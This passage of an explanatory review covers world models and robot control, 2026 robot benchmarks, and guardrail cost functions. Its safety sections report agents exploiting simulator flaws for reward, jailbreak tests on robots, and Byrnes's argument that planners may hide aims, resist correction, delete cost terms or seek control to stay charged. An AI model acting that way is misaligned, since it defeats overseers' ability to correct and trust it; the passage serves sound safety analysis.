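e_T = ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

If each step adds an error of ε = 0.2 cm and multiplies the existing error by L = 1.5, the error after five steps is about 2.6 cm, instead of the 1 cm that would result from adding the five errors. A world model that is accurate over one step can therefore be useless over twenty.

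LeCun makes a similar argument against language models. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01 and n = 100, that is 37%. LeCun concluded in 2023 that this flaw was unfixable without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, and a model can recover if it checks its work or sees that its code has failed. Errors also compound in a world model's predictions, and the robot corrects them with new observations.

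### Agents that act through a workspace

In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié and colleagues added a world model to a frozen global latent workspace. The world model was a small recurrent network trained to predict the next workspace vector, the reward and whether the task was over, given the current workspace vector and an action. They trained the agent's policy on these predictions. Each imagined episode started from a real observation, and the world model generated everything after that. The researchers regularly collected new experience from the real environment, which could correct the world model's errors.

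In the task of centring and turning a shape, this agent performed well after about 20,000 steps in the environment. Dreamer, an established method that also learns from imagined episodes, needed about 200,000. An agent with a workspace but no world model also needed about 200,000, which suggests that the workspace and the world model help in different ways. The 20,000 steps exclude the data used to train the workspace beforehand, and Dreamer's final performance was slightly better. An agent that needs fewer real trials has fewer chances to cause damage while it learns, but results from moving one shape on a black background are weak evidence about robots.

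Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues used a more realistic setting in *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent embodied in a realistic multimodal environment* (2024). Their agent navigated simulated 3D buildings using sight and sound. It did better than a standard recurrent network when both had a small working memory. They also found that meaningful patterns of attention developed in the workspace only when the task was complex enough and training was suitably constrained, so building a workspace into an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it as intended.

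In *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace*, Kuske and VanRullen (2025) studied how a workspace links scenes to actions. An affordance is an action that a scene makes possible, such as walking forward down an open corridor. They recorded 850,000 image-action pairs from an agent playing a 3D video game. They then trained a workspace to connect a 64-number code for each image with four numbers for the action: forward or back, left or right, jumping, and turning.

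From an image alone, the workspace identified the agent's action correctly in 74% of cases. Kuske and VanRullen don't compare this with a simple rule such as always choosing the most common action, so it is hard to know how good 74% is. Scenes with similar actions formed clusters, though less clearly for turning. The workspace could also generate scenes from actions. Changing the action code towards forward movement produced scenes with more open space ahead, and changing it towards backward movement produced walls.

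The code for a scene includes what an agent did there, which is a concrete form of grounding. But the workspace learned from another agent's recordings and never controlled anything itself. It learned which actions went with a scene, including any bad habits that agent had, but not what those actions would cause.

### Extending a language model to movement

Google's SayCan system, released in April 2022, used a language model to break a job into steps, such as getting a rag and going to the spill to clean it up. Separate software produced the robot's movements, and this was the harder problem, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

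A year later, Google researchers took a language model that accepted images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. It takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the position and rotation of the gripper. To express these numbers as tokens, RT-2 divides each number's range into 256 steps. If a movement can be anywhere from −10 to 10 cm, each step covers about 0.08 cm.

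Training works much as it does for text. The model learns to assign high probability to the tokens that encode the demonstrator's action, given the image and the instruction. It doesn't have to predict the result of that action, so a robot can imitate a careful demonstration without representing what the demonstrator was trying to avoid.

Large models are slow. The biggest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and could give only one to three commands a second. The startup Physical Intelligence built a smaller model, π0, with 3.3 billion parameters. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth path, producing one second of movement in 73 milliseconds. A robot that carries out the whole second before looking again can't react to anything that moves in the meantime.

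Engineers often combine a slow model that reasons with a fast one that controls movement. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu describe Google's reasoning model as a "high-level brain" that plans a task and leaves the movement to a vision-language-action model. The company Figure uses three levels in its Helix 02 system, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The top level handles language and planning, the middle level turns sensor readings into joint movements, and the bottom level keeps the robot balanced. That bottom level's network has only 10 million parameters and replaced more than 100,000 lines of handwritten code.

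This arrangement resembles Zador and colleagues' proposal to place reflex-like controllers beneath learned policies. But Helix's bottom level is also learned, so it doesn't have the formal guarantees they wanted.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Claude plays robotics* that a legged robot needs to make about 83 decisions a second to keep its balance. The following rates show why a general language model needs a faster controller beneath it.

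| Controller | Decisions per second | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 02, bottom level | 1,000 | Balance and coordination |
| Helix 02, middle level | 200 | Joint movements |
| Largest version of RT-2 | 1–3 | Gripper movements |
| General language model, answering without written reasoning | 0.2–0.4 | Direct control of joints |

A slow model can also make a fast one worse. When Berman and colleagues had general language models supervise a vision-language-action model that controlled a robot arm, the pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. Earlier language models removed most of its performance, while the best recent ones recovered most of it and were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do alone. A supervisor that can veto movements therefore adds safety only if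 it can tell bad movements from good ones.

### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that works with a separate reasoning model. A humanoid robot running the system sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order required for each car. The developers had given the models several weeks of additional training for this task.

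A success rate of 96% still means one failure in every 25 attempts. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that a DeepMind director said removing the last 4% would be difficult. Success rates also vary greatly between tasks that look alike. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*.

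General language models have improved even faster. In tests Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, the best model completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks when it directly controlled a simulated arm, and none could make a humanoid stand up from the floor. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, put a block into a bowl 95% of the time in a test by the robotics evaluator Robocurve, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

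Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test from November, in which nine general language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, after which it could keep only its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

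GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot around packages to a goal without moving the packages. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

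The models controlled the robot by writing and running code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot carried it pressed between its palms.

Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports a harder test, Robots' Last Exam, in which a model has to complete a whole job, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one when they controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models completed a job when they had to use a simulated robot with a body and two arms. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 single steps when the scene was already prepared. Small errors also add up in this test, since a misplaced cup can make every later step impossible.

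### Can language models act in the physical world?

A language model can use images from a robot's camera to work out what to do, write a program to do it and improve the program after practice, so the general claim that language models cannot act is now false. In 2023, LeCun said that language models can't really plan and aren't good at using tools. He also pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in minutes, while no robot could.

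Unloading and reloading a dishwasher remains difficult for general language models. Figure's Helix 02 has done it in a four-minute demonstration of 61 actions, but the dishes were plastic and Figure didn't say how many attempts it took. There is therefore still support for a narrower version of LeCun's claim, that language and code are a poor substitute for practice at gripping things. This fits the earlier finding that language models' ratings of words differ most from people's when the ratings concern movement.

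RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, shows the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the ranking, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that it did best on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. The best specialised robot models did better on tasks that required precision. With a different mix of tasks, one of these specialised models would have come first.

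The software between a model and a robot can matter as much as the model. Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust its movement speed and to send several commands at once. With these tools, the same model stood three bottles upright in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. A failure with a robot is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit on language models.

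Some researchers expect one large model to handle both reasoning and movement. Others expect robots to keep a small local model, because a large one reacts too slowly and would leave the robot unable to act if its connection failed. In either case, the division between language models and acting systems is becoming less useful for judging safety, because the same model that answers questions can now move a robot, and any errors or hidden goals it has can affect the robot's actions.

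### Plans that exploit errors in the model

A planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to choose plans whose cost the world model underestimates. Suppose that 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and that the model's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will typically be about 7.5, which is 2.5 below the true cost of the chosen plan. Searching more plans widens this gap. With 10,000 plans, the lowest estimate falls to about 6.1.

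The errors in this example are random, but in practice a world model is likely to make its largest errors in situations that were rare in its training data. If it was trained only on careful demonstrations, the data may not include an arm hitting a glass. The model could then predict that the arm will pass harmlessly through the space where the glass stands, and the planner would choose this route because it is shorter.

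In 2023, LeCun listed preventing bad plans in uncertain situations as an unsolved problem. The variable z partly solves it, because a planner can try several values of z and choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. But this covers only outcomes that the world model has learned to predict. Frequently taking new images also helps with gradual errors, like the one with the gripper and the cup, but it can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

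Agents can exploit errors in simulators built by people, too. Einsia AI (2026) warns that an agent may earn a reward without doing the task, by passing through objects or making impossible movements. To reduce this risk, the company uses a separate AI agent to check its simulated environments for these flaws. A policy that has learned to exploit them may fail on a real robot. It may also have learned to push hard against things that offered no resistance in the simulation.

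### Unfamiliar scenes

A policy trained on demonstrations has a related weakness. When it makes a small mistake, the camera shows a scene slightly different from any in the demonstrations. The next movement is then less reliable, which takes the robot further from the scenes it was trained on. Demonstrations that include recoveries can reduce this problem, but people can't demonstrate a recovery from every possible mistake.

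Figure tested how well its robots could tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. The robots completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained the same way but without Figure's large collection of data about human behaviour completed only 9%. Broad experience of physical tasks helps, which supports the case for grounding, but the better version still failed in almost half of the trials.

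Scores also depend on how varied the test is. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the leading systems succeeded almost 90% of the time on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks, but that the best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of 1,000 household tasks, was 12.4%. Epoch AI warns that most demonstrations use robots adapted to one task in one setting, and advises against assuming that an ability transfers unless someone has shown that it does.

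Some important differences are hard to anticipate. Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on almost every surface, but it tripped on one very rough carpet, and the company responded by buying many carpets.

### Measuring physical harm

Artificial Analysis ran an extra dishwasher test with a breakable dish. The models knew that the dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Even one such failure could be serious if a robot were handling a pan of hot oil or a person's hand.

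ResponsibleRobotBench tests robots on tasks with hazards such as electrical faults, fires and risks to people. The best model in Stanford's report completed 64% of the tasks safely. This score combines skill and caution, since a robot can fail by acting dangerously or by not finishing the task.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak tests whether people can trick a robot into doing something dangerous by disguising the request. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of these attempts, compared with 82% for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Even a robot that refuses dangerous requests can hurt someone by accident while carrying out a harmless one.

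Another DeepMind test, ASIMOV-Agentic, more closely reflects how these systems divide their work. It measures whether the reasoning model can refuse unsafe actions by the vision-language-action model, and whether the robot asks for human help when uncertain. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can also stop the robot when it detects people approaching.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 also checks the robot's reasoning for hazards while the robot acts. This raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% when obstacles were nearby and by 43% when people were nearby. A 43% rise could take the rate from 50% to about 72%, or from 65% to about 93%, so the increase alone doesn't show how safe the robot is around people.

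These checks also need to be fast. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay. If a stop command took half a second to arrive, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second would move 70 cm in that time. DeepMind also offers a smaller model that runs on the robot, and a simple local sensor could stop the motors without waiting for either model.

The ASIMOV results concern systems built on language models, so they can't show whether a robot that plans with a world model would be safer. Such a robot could in principle reject a movement because it predicts an injury, but only if the world model predicts injuries reliably and the planner hasn't found harmful movements that the model wrongly predicts are safe. Factories also still rely on separating robots from people. When BMW used Figure's robots for ten months to place more than 90,000 metal parts for welding, it installed extra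 safety barriers and partitions.

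## Where the goals and guardrails sit

A planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so whoever writes the cost function decides what the agent will try to do. LeCun considers this a safety advantage over language models. In his 2023 talk, he argued that guardrails, which are extra cost terms for harmful outcomes, can make such systems safe. Engineers can inspect and change an explicit cost function, but it protects people only if it describes what they want and the agent predicts harm correctly.

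### LeCun's cost module

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that measures how bad a state is for the agent at that moment. The critic is a trained network that predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow later. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded limits on behaviour as examples of intrinsic cost. Both parts can contain several terms, so the cost of a state s is

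C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

where the IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms are the critic's predictions, and u and v are weights.

Suppose a delivery robot has a high intrinsic cost when its battery is nearly empty. If its planner predicts only ten seconds ahead, it assigns no cost to driving away from the charger. A critic trained on earlier trips can assign that move a high cost, because an empty battery often followed.

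*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), a critique of the design, collects the position paper's remarks on the intrinsic cost module. In a robot, this module might include terms that penalise excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy, and others that reward curiosity, human company and signs of joy in people nearby. LeCun wants the module to be immutable, because an agent that could retrain its own drives might drift towards bad behaviour. But he also lets the configurator, which prepares the other modules for a task, modulate the intrinsic cost. If the configurator could set a guardrail's weight close to zero, the guardrail would be useless even though it was fixed, so engineers would have to limit the configurator too.

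During planning, the agent adds the guardrails to the cost of its task:

J = Σₜ [Task(ŝₜ) + Σⱼ wⱼGⱼ(ŝₜ)]

Here ŝₜ is the predicted state at step t, and each guardrail G has a weight w. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, not only the last. A route that passes too close to a child therefore gets a high cost even if it ends in the right place. In LeCun's hierarchical version, each level of planning has its own guardrails.

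LeCun would build chatbots the same way. The system would first search for a latent vector that represents a good answer, with guardrails for factuality and toxicity, and a language model would then put the vector into words. He argued that such a chatbot wouldn't need reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### The contrast with learned instruction-following

A language model has no separate component for its goals. Developers train it on examples and rewards until it usually follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and this training changes the same weights that store its knowledge of grammar and geography. Because its aversion to harm has no numeric setting, developers who want to strengthen it have to rewrite the model's instructions or retrain the model, and then test whether the change worked.

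In LeCun's design, developers could directly change the cost that the system tries to minimize, but someone must first supply a function that measures harm. This is fairly easy for the force of a collision and much harder for deception. A guardrail for factuality would probably have to be a trained network, which would make errors of its own, and LeCun listed how to train cost modules as an open problem.

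A language model has learned from text roughly what people mean by "harm". In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of asking a coding assistant to make sure a file has no memory leaks. Deleting all the code would literally satisfy the request. Language models usually don't do this, although he allows that they sometimes might. An engineer who writes a cost function, however, has to rule out such solutions explicitly.

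### What a guardrail can detect

Suppose a robot can choose between two plans. Plan A has a task cost of 1, and plan B, which takes longer, has a task cost of 3. The world model predicts no harm from either. With a weight of 10 on harm, the total costs are 1 and 3, so the planner picks A. If A's true harm is 5, its true cost is 1 + 10 × 5 = 51. The planner missed this because the guardrail, though sound, scored a predicted state that was false.

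A heavier weight doesn't help, because the predicted harm is still zero. An estimate of the world model's uncertainty does.

| What the world model predicts for plan A | Weight on harm | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 10 | 1 | 3 | A |
| No harm | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | A |
| A 10% chance of harm 5, planning for the average case | 10 | 6 | 3 | B |
| A 10% chance of harm 5, planning for the worst case | 10 | 51 | 3 | B |

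If the planner uses the average, it switches to B once the predicted chance of harm exceeds 4%. A planner that always prepares for the worst case would switch at any chance above zero, which could stop a robot from doing anything useful near people.

A weighted guardrail also lets the agent accept harm in exchange for success. If plan B had a task cost of 60, the planner would choose A even if it correctly predicted the harm, because 51 is less than 60. Engineers can prevent this with a constraint that rejects every plan whose predicted harm exceeds a limit. The robot then needs a safe fallback for when no plan passes. But a constraint wouldn't have caught the original mistake either, since plan A's predicted harm was zero.

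*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such prediction errors from specification errors, in which the cost function omits a hazard. If the harm term covers people but not dogs, the robot could run over a dog even with a perfect world model. The survey recommends that researchers separate the two kinds of error so that they don't blame the world model for a missing safety objective or a complete objective for wrong predictions.

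### Experiments with safety constraints

Many researchers train agents to earn as much reward as possible while keeping expected harm within a budget d:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is the safety cost, E is the average over many runs, and γ gives later steps less weight. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, points out that such a budget doesn't guarantee that any single run is safe. With a budget of 0.1 per trip, a robot could make 99 harmless trips and then one with a safety cost of 5, and its average would be only 0.05.

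In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, agents trained without constraints earned high rewards but broke the safety limits. Two kinds of constrained training reduced these violations. Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty for harm during training, kept agents within the limits more consistently than constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each update to the policy. *Physical AI* also describes SafeVLA, a method for vision-language-action models that reduced total safety violations without lowering task success. This result covers only the hazards tested.

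A planner can also apply the limit while it searches. In constrained cross-entropy planning, it samples many action sequences, discards those whose predicted harm is over the limit, keeps the best of the rest, and samples new sequences near those. This method treats the predictions as exact. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) introduced SPOWL, a planner that instead adjusts the limit according to its current estimates of harm. Agents can still cause harm while those estimates are poor. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, an earlier system, CASE, showed that constrained agents with world models can break safety limits while they learn and explore.

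*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a more powerful search strengthens a planner's tendency to choose plans that its world model misjudges. The researchers compared each plan's predicted return with the return the agent then received. All the planners overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 units when they looked 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 units at 30 steps. Much of this was to be expected, because the researchers had fitted the long-term value estimate to err on the high side. They found no evidence that combining gradient-based search with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

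This is mildly reassuring about search methods, but the comparison measured overestimation of reward, not overlooked harm. The agents also broke the safety limit in some runs, even with a safety margin of 0.1 or more. About two-thirds of these violations came in the first 300 steps, and the median violation came between steps 154 and 234, depending on the planner.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) sets its safety margin from measured errors, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. It converts the vectors predicted by a frozen JEPA world model into a path in physical space and estimates where the unsafe areas are. Suppose researchers measure the prediction error on 99 new examples and the 95th smallest is 8 cm. The shield would then accept a plan only if its predicted path stays at least 8 cm from every unsafe area. In situations similar to the examples, the error should exceed 8 cm no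 more than 5% of the time. A planner that searches for unusual plans may create situations unlike the examples, where the 5% limit would no longer hold.

Margins also can't help with a hazard that the system doesn't represent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examined safety filters that classify each latent state as safe or unsafe, and showed that a robot's policy can become unsafe when the latent state lacks the information that the constraint depends on. For example, an ordinary camera can't show how hot a pan is. JEPA models may add to this risk because their training allows them to leave out details that are hard to predict, some of which could be dangerous.

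Even the task cost can be hard to define. V-JEPA 2 uses the distance between latent vectors, which may be small for two places on opposite sides of a wall even though a robot would have to go a long way round. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) adjusted the vectors so that distance reflects the cost of reaching the goal. This improved planning on simple control tasks, but the paper, which LeCun co-wrote, describes JEPA models' ability to support planning as still limited.

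### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes expects advanced AI to have an architecture much like LeCun's, and the two agree that the intrinsic cost module determines what the agent pursues. Byrnes objects that nobody knows what to put in that module.

Many ordinary drives conflict with human control. A robot that avoids an empty battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to charge it, and a curious robot has a reason to seek new experiences without permission. Designers can't simply remove such drives, because an agent probably needs curiosity to learn. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar incentives.

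The agent therefore needs a drive for kindness or obedience strong enough to prevail, and LeCun's paper describes one in only a few phrases. Byrnes tried to turn them into a procedure. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame on five questions, such as whether people nearby were joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost. The robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them drugs that made them thank it continually.

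Planning makes such errors more likely to matter. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must score plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search can exploit errors in both networks, as well as in the world model. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot that likes videos of happy people starts editing its own videos and finds strange textures that score higher than any real person.

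Engineers now correct such behaviour by turning the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle to its aims. It might then hide those aims or prevent people from changing them.

He describes another risk in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities). In most systems that combine a world model with reinforcement learning, a cost term that has never been triggered does not affect the agent's current goals, so an agent that could edit its own code might delete the term before it took effect.

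LeCun's design is less exposed to this risk, because its planner applies the guardrails directly to predicted states, including states the agent has never been in. But the planner predicts only a limited way ahead, and beyond that the agent relies on the critic, which can't have learned to predict a cost that has always been zero.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that search finds unintended solutions. Byrnes cites a program that evolved to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. The claim that future agents will outwit their programmers is a prediction about systems nobody has built. Byrnes calls the approach "terrifying" but not "guaranteed-fatal", and thinks a solution probably exists.

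### Replies and proposed repairs

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's latent vectors, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network generalise, but said it would make labelling harder. A vector might represent someone as physically comfortable, distressed, or both, and people would have to know which before they could rate it. The vectors would also change as the agent learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed the same. Engineers could freeze the perception module too, but then the agent couldn't learn to recognise new things. Another commenter suggested updating the world model only between versions, slowly enough for people to check each one.

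*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes a more specific repair, the Altruism Controller. This module would track how much a plan's score depends on concern for people and how much on power, resources and similar goals. Saving energy can reasonably dominate when a robot opens a cabinet, but people's happiness should matter more when it plans a whole day. If power or resources influenced a daily plan unusually strongly, the controller would make the agent plan again or change its settings.

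According to the proposal itself, the controller could fail, and a robot able to tamper with its own code could also change the "immutable" intrinsic cost. The controller also wouldn't catch the robot that drugs people, because that plan's high score comes from the terms meant to measure concern for them.

The same post suggests extra critics that judge whether a plan meets human standards of ethics, science and reasoning. People disagree about these standards, so Byrnes replied with a simpler case in which one person, Alice, decides everything. He wrote that even then he wouldn't know what code to write.

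LeCun doesn't expect anyone to solve the whole problem in advance. He would develop safe objectives through trial and error in isolated test systems. He compares this work to writing laws, which are objectives for people and organisations, and to making turbojets safe, which took continual refinement. He thinks people who fear that machines will want to dominate are projecting human nature onto them, because intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power even in people. If criminals obtained powerful AI, he expects better AI systems would police it.

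Trial and error works well for a robot arm, because its failures are visible and usually limited. Byrnes is concerned with an agent that behaves well in the test system because it expects people to correct it otherwise, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal that motive. LeCun's reply about dominance also doesn't address the battery example, in which the robot seeks control only to stay charged.

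They agree more about the value of separate modules. Byrnes says it helps to know which part of the system is the world model and which is the critic, even if the numbers inside each are uninterpretable. If researchers could read the critic well enough, they could check the agent's aims directly and wouldn't need a perfect intrinsic cost. A commenter warned that the labels may be misleading, because a trained critic could learn to do some planning and the actor could acquire preferences that differ from the critic's.

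### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes bases his own approach on the brain's learning and steering subsystems. In *Two subsystems* (2026), the revised third part of his series on brain-like AI, he estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and its output is useless until experience shapes it. The steering subsystem contains evolved reflexes and drives, and sends rewards to the learning subsystem. It corresponds roughly to LeCun's intrinsic cost, although LeCun compares that module to the amygdala.

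The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing, as an escape reflex in mice shows. A circuit in the brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. The visual cortex could learn to recognise birds far more precisely, but the genome can't connect the reflex to the cortical neurons that come to represent birds, because it can't specify in advance which neurons those will be.

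An engineer who writes a fixed cost function has the same problem. A trained world model may represent kindness well, but nobody knows beforehand which pattern will represent it. The engineer can install simple fixed detectors for heat, force or a person's outline, like those in the mouse. These cover only hazards that someone can describe in advance, and human compassion evidently responds to much more than that. Byrnes most wants neuroscientists to work out how a primitive steering subsystem produces compassion.

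Byrnes doesn't expect a machine that learns like a brain to have human motives automatically.

| Kind of drive | Examples | Would a brain-like AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps attention to people and language | Yes |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if researchers discover how they work and developers include them |
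| Drives unlike any animal's | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a solar cell, doing what a supervisor wants | Yes, by default, though nobody knows how to write the last one |

He puts compassion in the second row because some sociopaths are highly competent without it.

Scientists disagree about the anatomy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's account as a remarkable synthesis, though the essay's author had proposed a related theory in 2016. In the 2026 update, Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. His safety argument depends less on that claim than it may seem to, because an AI that learns from rewards needs a reward function however the brain works. He points out that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received zero reward,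 it would act at random forever and never start pursuing a goal such as justice.

The AI researcher Dileep George agrees with much of Byrnes's picture of the brain and wants to discover how the cortex learns. He hopes people can keep strong AI as a tool and deal with problems as it gradually develops. Byrnes replies that understanding the cortex would make AI more capable without showing anyone how to give it good motives, so researchers should work on motives first. He also doubts that people reliably solve a problem once it becomes obvious. The Soviet Union, for example, ratified the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly continued a huge weapons programme. Gradual development would still give researchers more to study than they have now, but they could lose that advantage if companies were earning money from the systems that needed fixing.

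### Controlled and social-instinct designs

In *Two paths forward* (2026), Byrnes describes two ways to build a safe brain-like AI. In a controlled design, developers decide what the AI should want, such as doing what its supervisor asks, and use the reward function and other tools to produce that motive. In a social-instinct design, developers follow his plan to copy and edit human social drives and let the AI form its own goals. They would base their confidence on how the goals arose rather than on knowing what they are.

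Byrnes is more optimistic about social instincts than about controlled designs, because social instincts can produce kindness in humans, while there is no example of a controlled design in nature. He recommends research on both, since developers could combine them, for example by giving an AI with a narrow task social instincts as protection against unexpected behaviour.

Editing the instincts may be difficult. Byrnes believes the circuits for compassion are separate from those for enjoying other people's misfortune, so developers might strengthen one and weaken the other. But he expects side effects, and some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate. Researchers are unlikely to copy human instincts completely, and the AI would have a different body and different experiences, so developers couldn't assume it would behave like a person. They would need a theory of how instincts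 and experience combine to produce values, and no such theory exists yet.

A loving upbringing wouldn't replace the instincts. Wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes don't acquire human values, and they sometimes seriously injure the people who raise them. Upbringing may still matter for an AI that has suitable instincts, as it does for children. But an AI that keeps learning after release will also learn from a world its developers don't control.

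Competition threatens both designs. A company might loosen the controls to make its AI faster, or replace generous instincts with more selfish ones.

### Why planners may be more dangerous than language models

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that brain-inspired designs are less safe than language models, contrary to the claim that they are safer. An AI can find ways to accomplish difficult things by imitating people who have done similar things or by searching for actions that lead to a desired outcome. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitation, so they also pick up ordinary human restraint. A planner, which relies on search, has only the restraint that its cost function supplies. If the cost function rewards a person's happiness, forcibly drugging the person may be the most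 reliable plan. If it penalizes lying only when someone detects it, the planner learns not to get caught.

A commenter objected that developers now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, and that the models might become better at pursuing goals while keeping the human values they started with. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning still explains only a small part of what language models can do, and that it makes them somewhat more ruthless. He expects developers either to stay with imitation and be overtaken by those who don't, or to add so much search that the protection disappears.

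The two kinds of system therefore differ partly in degree. A language model trained heavily on rewards has some of the planner's problem, and a planner could use a language model's understanding of people to score predicted outcomes. Byrnes doubts that this would be safe, because a strong planner would learn to fool the language model. He compares it to paying a clever person to spend years getting high scores from a language model, since that person would probably become an expert at tricking it.

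Designers could also penalise plans that differ too much from familiar ones. Byrnes accepts that this would reduce the danger, but expects developers to weaken the penalty because they want AI that invents new things. That concern is reasonable for a machine meant to run a company or do original science. But a robot that sorts car parts doesn't need original plans, so its developers could keep the penalty high and lose little.

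## How such systems represent themselves

A robot that plans around people has to predict where its own arm will be, and its supervisor has to know when the robot's predictions are unreliable. These tasks require different self-models. A system can represent its body, its attention, its knowledge and errors, or itself as a character with a history.

| What the system represents | How it can learn this | What the self-model is for |
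|---|---|---|
| Its body | It moves and compares its sensor readings with its predictions | Planning movements and detecting damage |
| Its attention | It tracks or predicts which inputs it is giving weight to | Controlling attention and coordinating with other agents |
| Its knowledge and errors | It learns to predict whether its own answers will be right | Asking for help or declining to act |
| Itself as a character with a history | It trains on one character's replies, or keeps a record of its past | Behaving consistently and noticing departures from its usual conduct |

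The philosopher Shaun Gallagher distinguishes a minimal self from a narrative self, which correspond roughly to the first and last rows. A researcher in the dialogue *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* argues that a sense of self appears in early infancy, probably before any autobiographical model develops. Language models, by contrast, acquire a character without having had a body.

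### Robots that learn their own bodies

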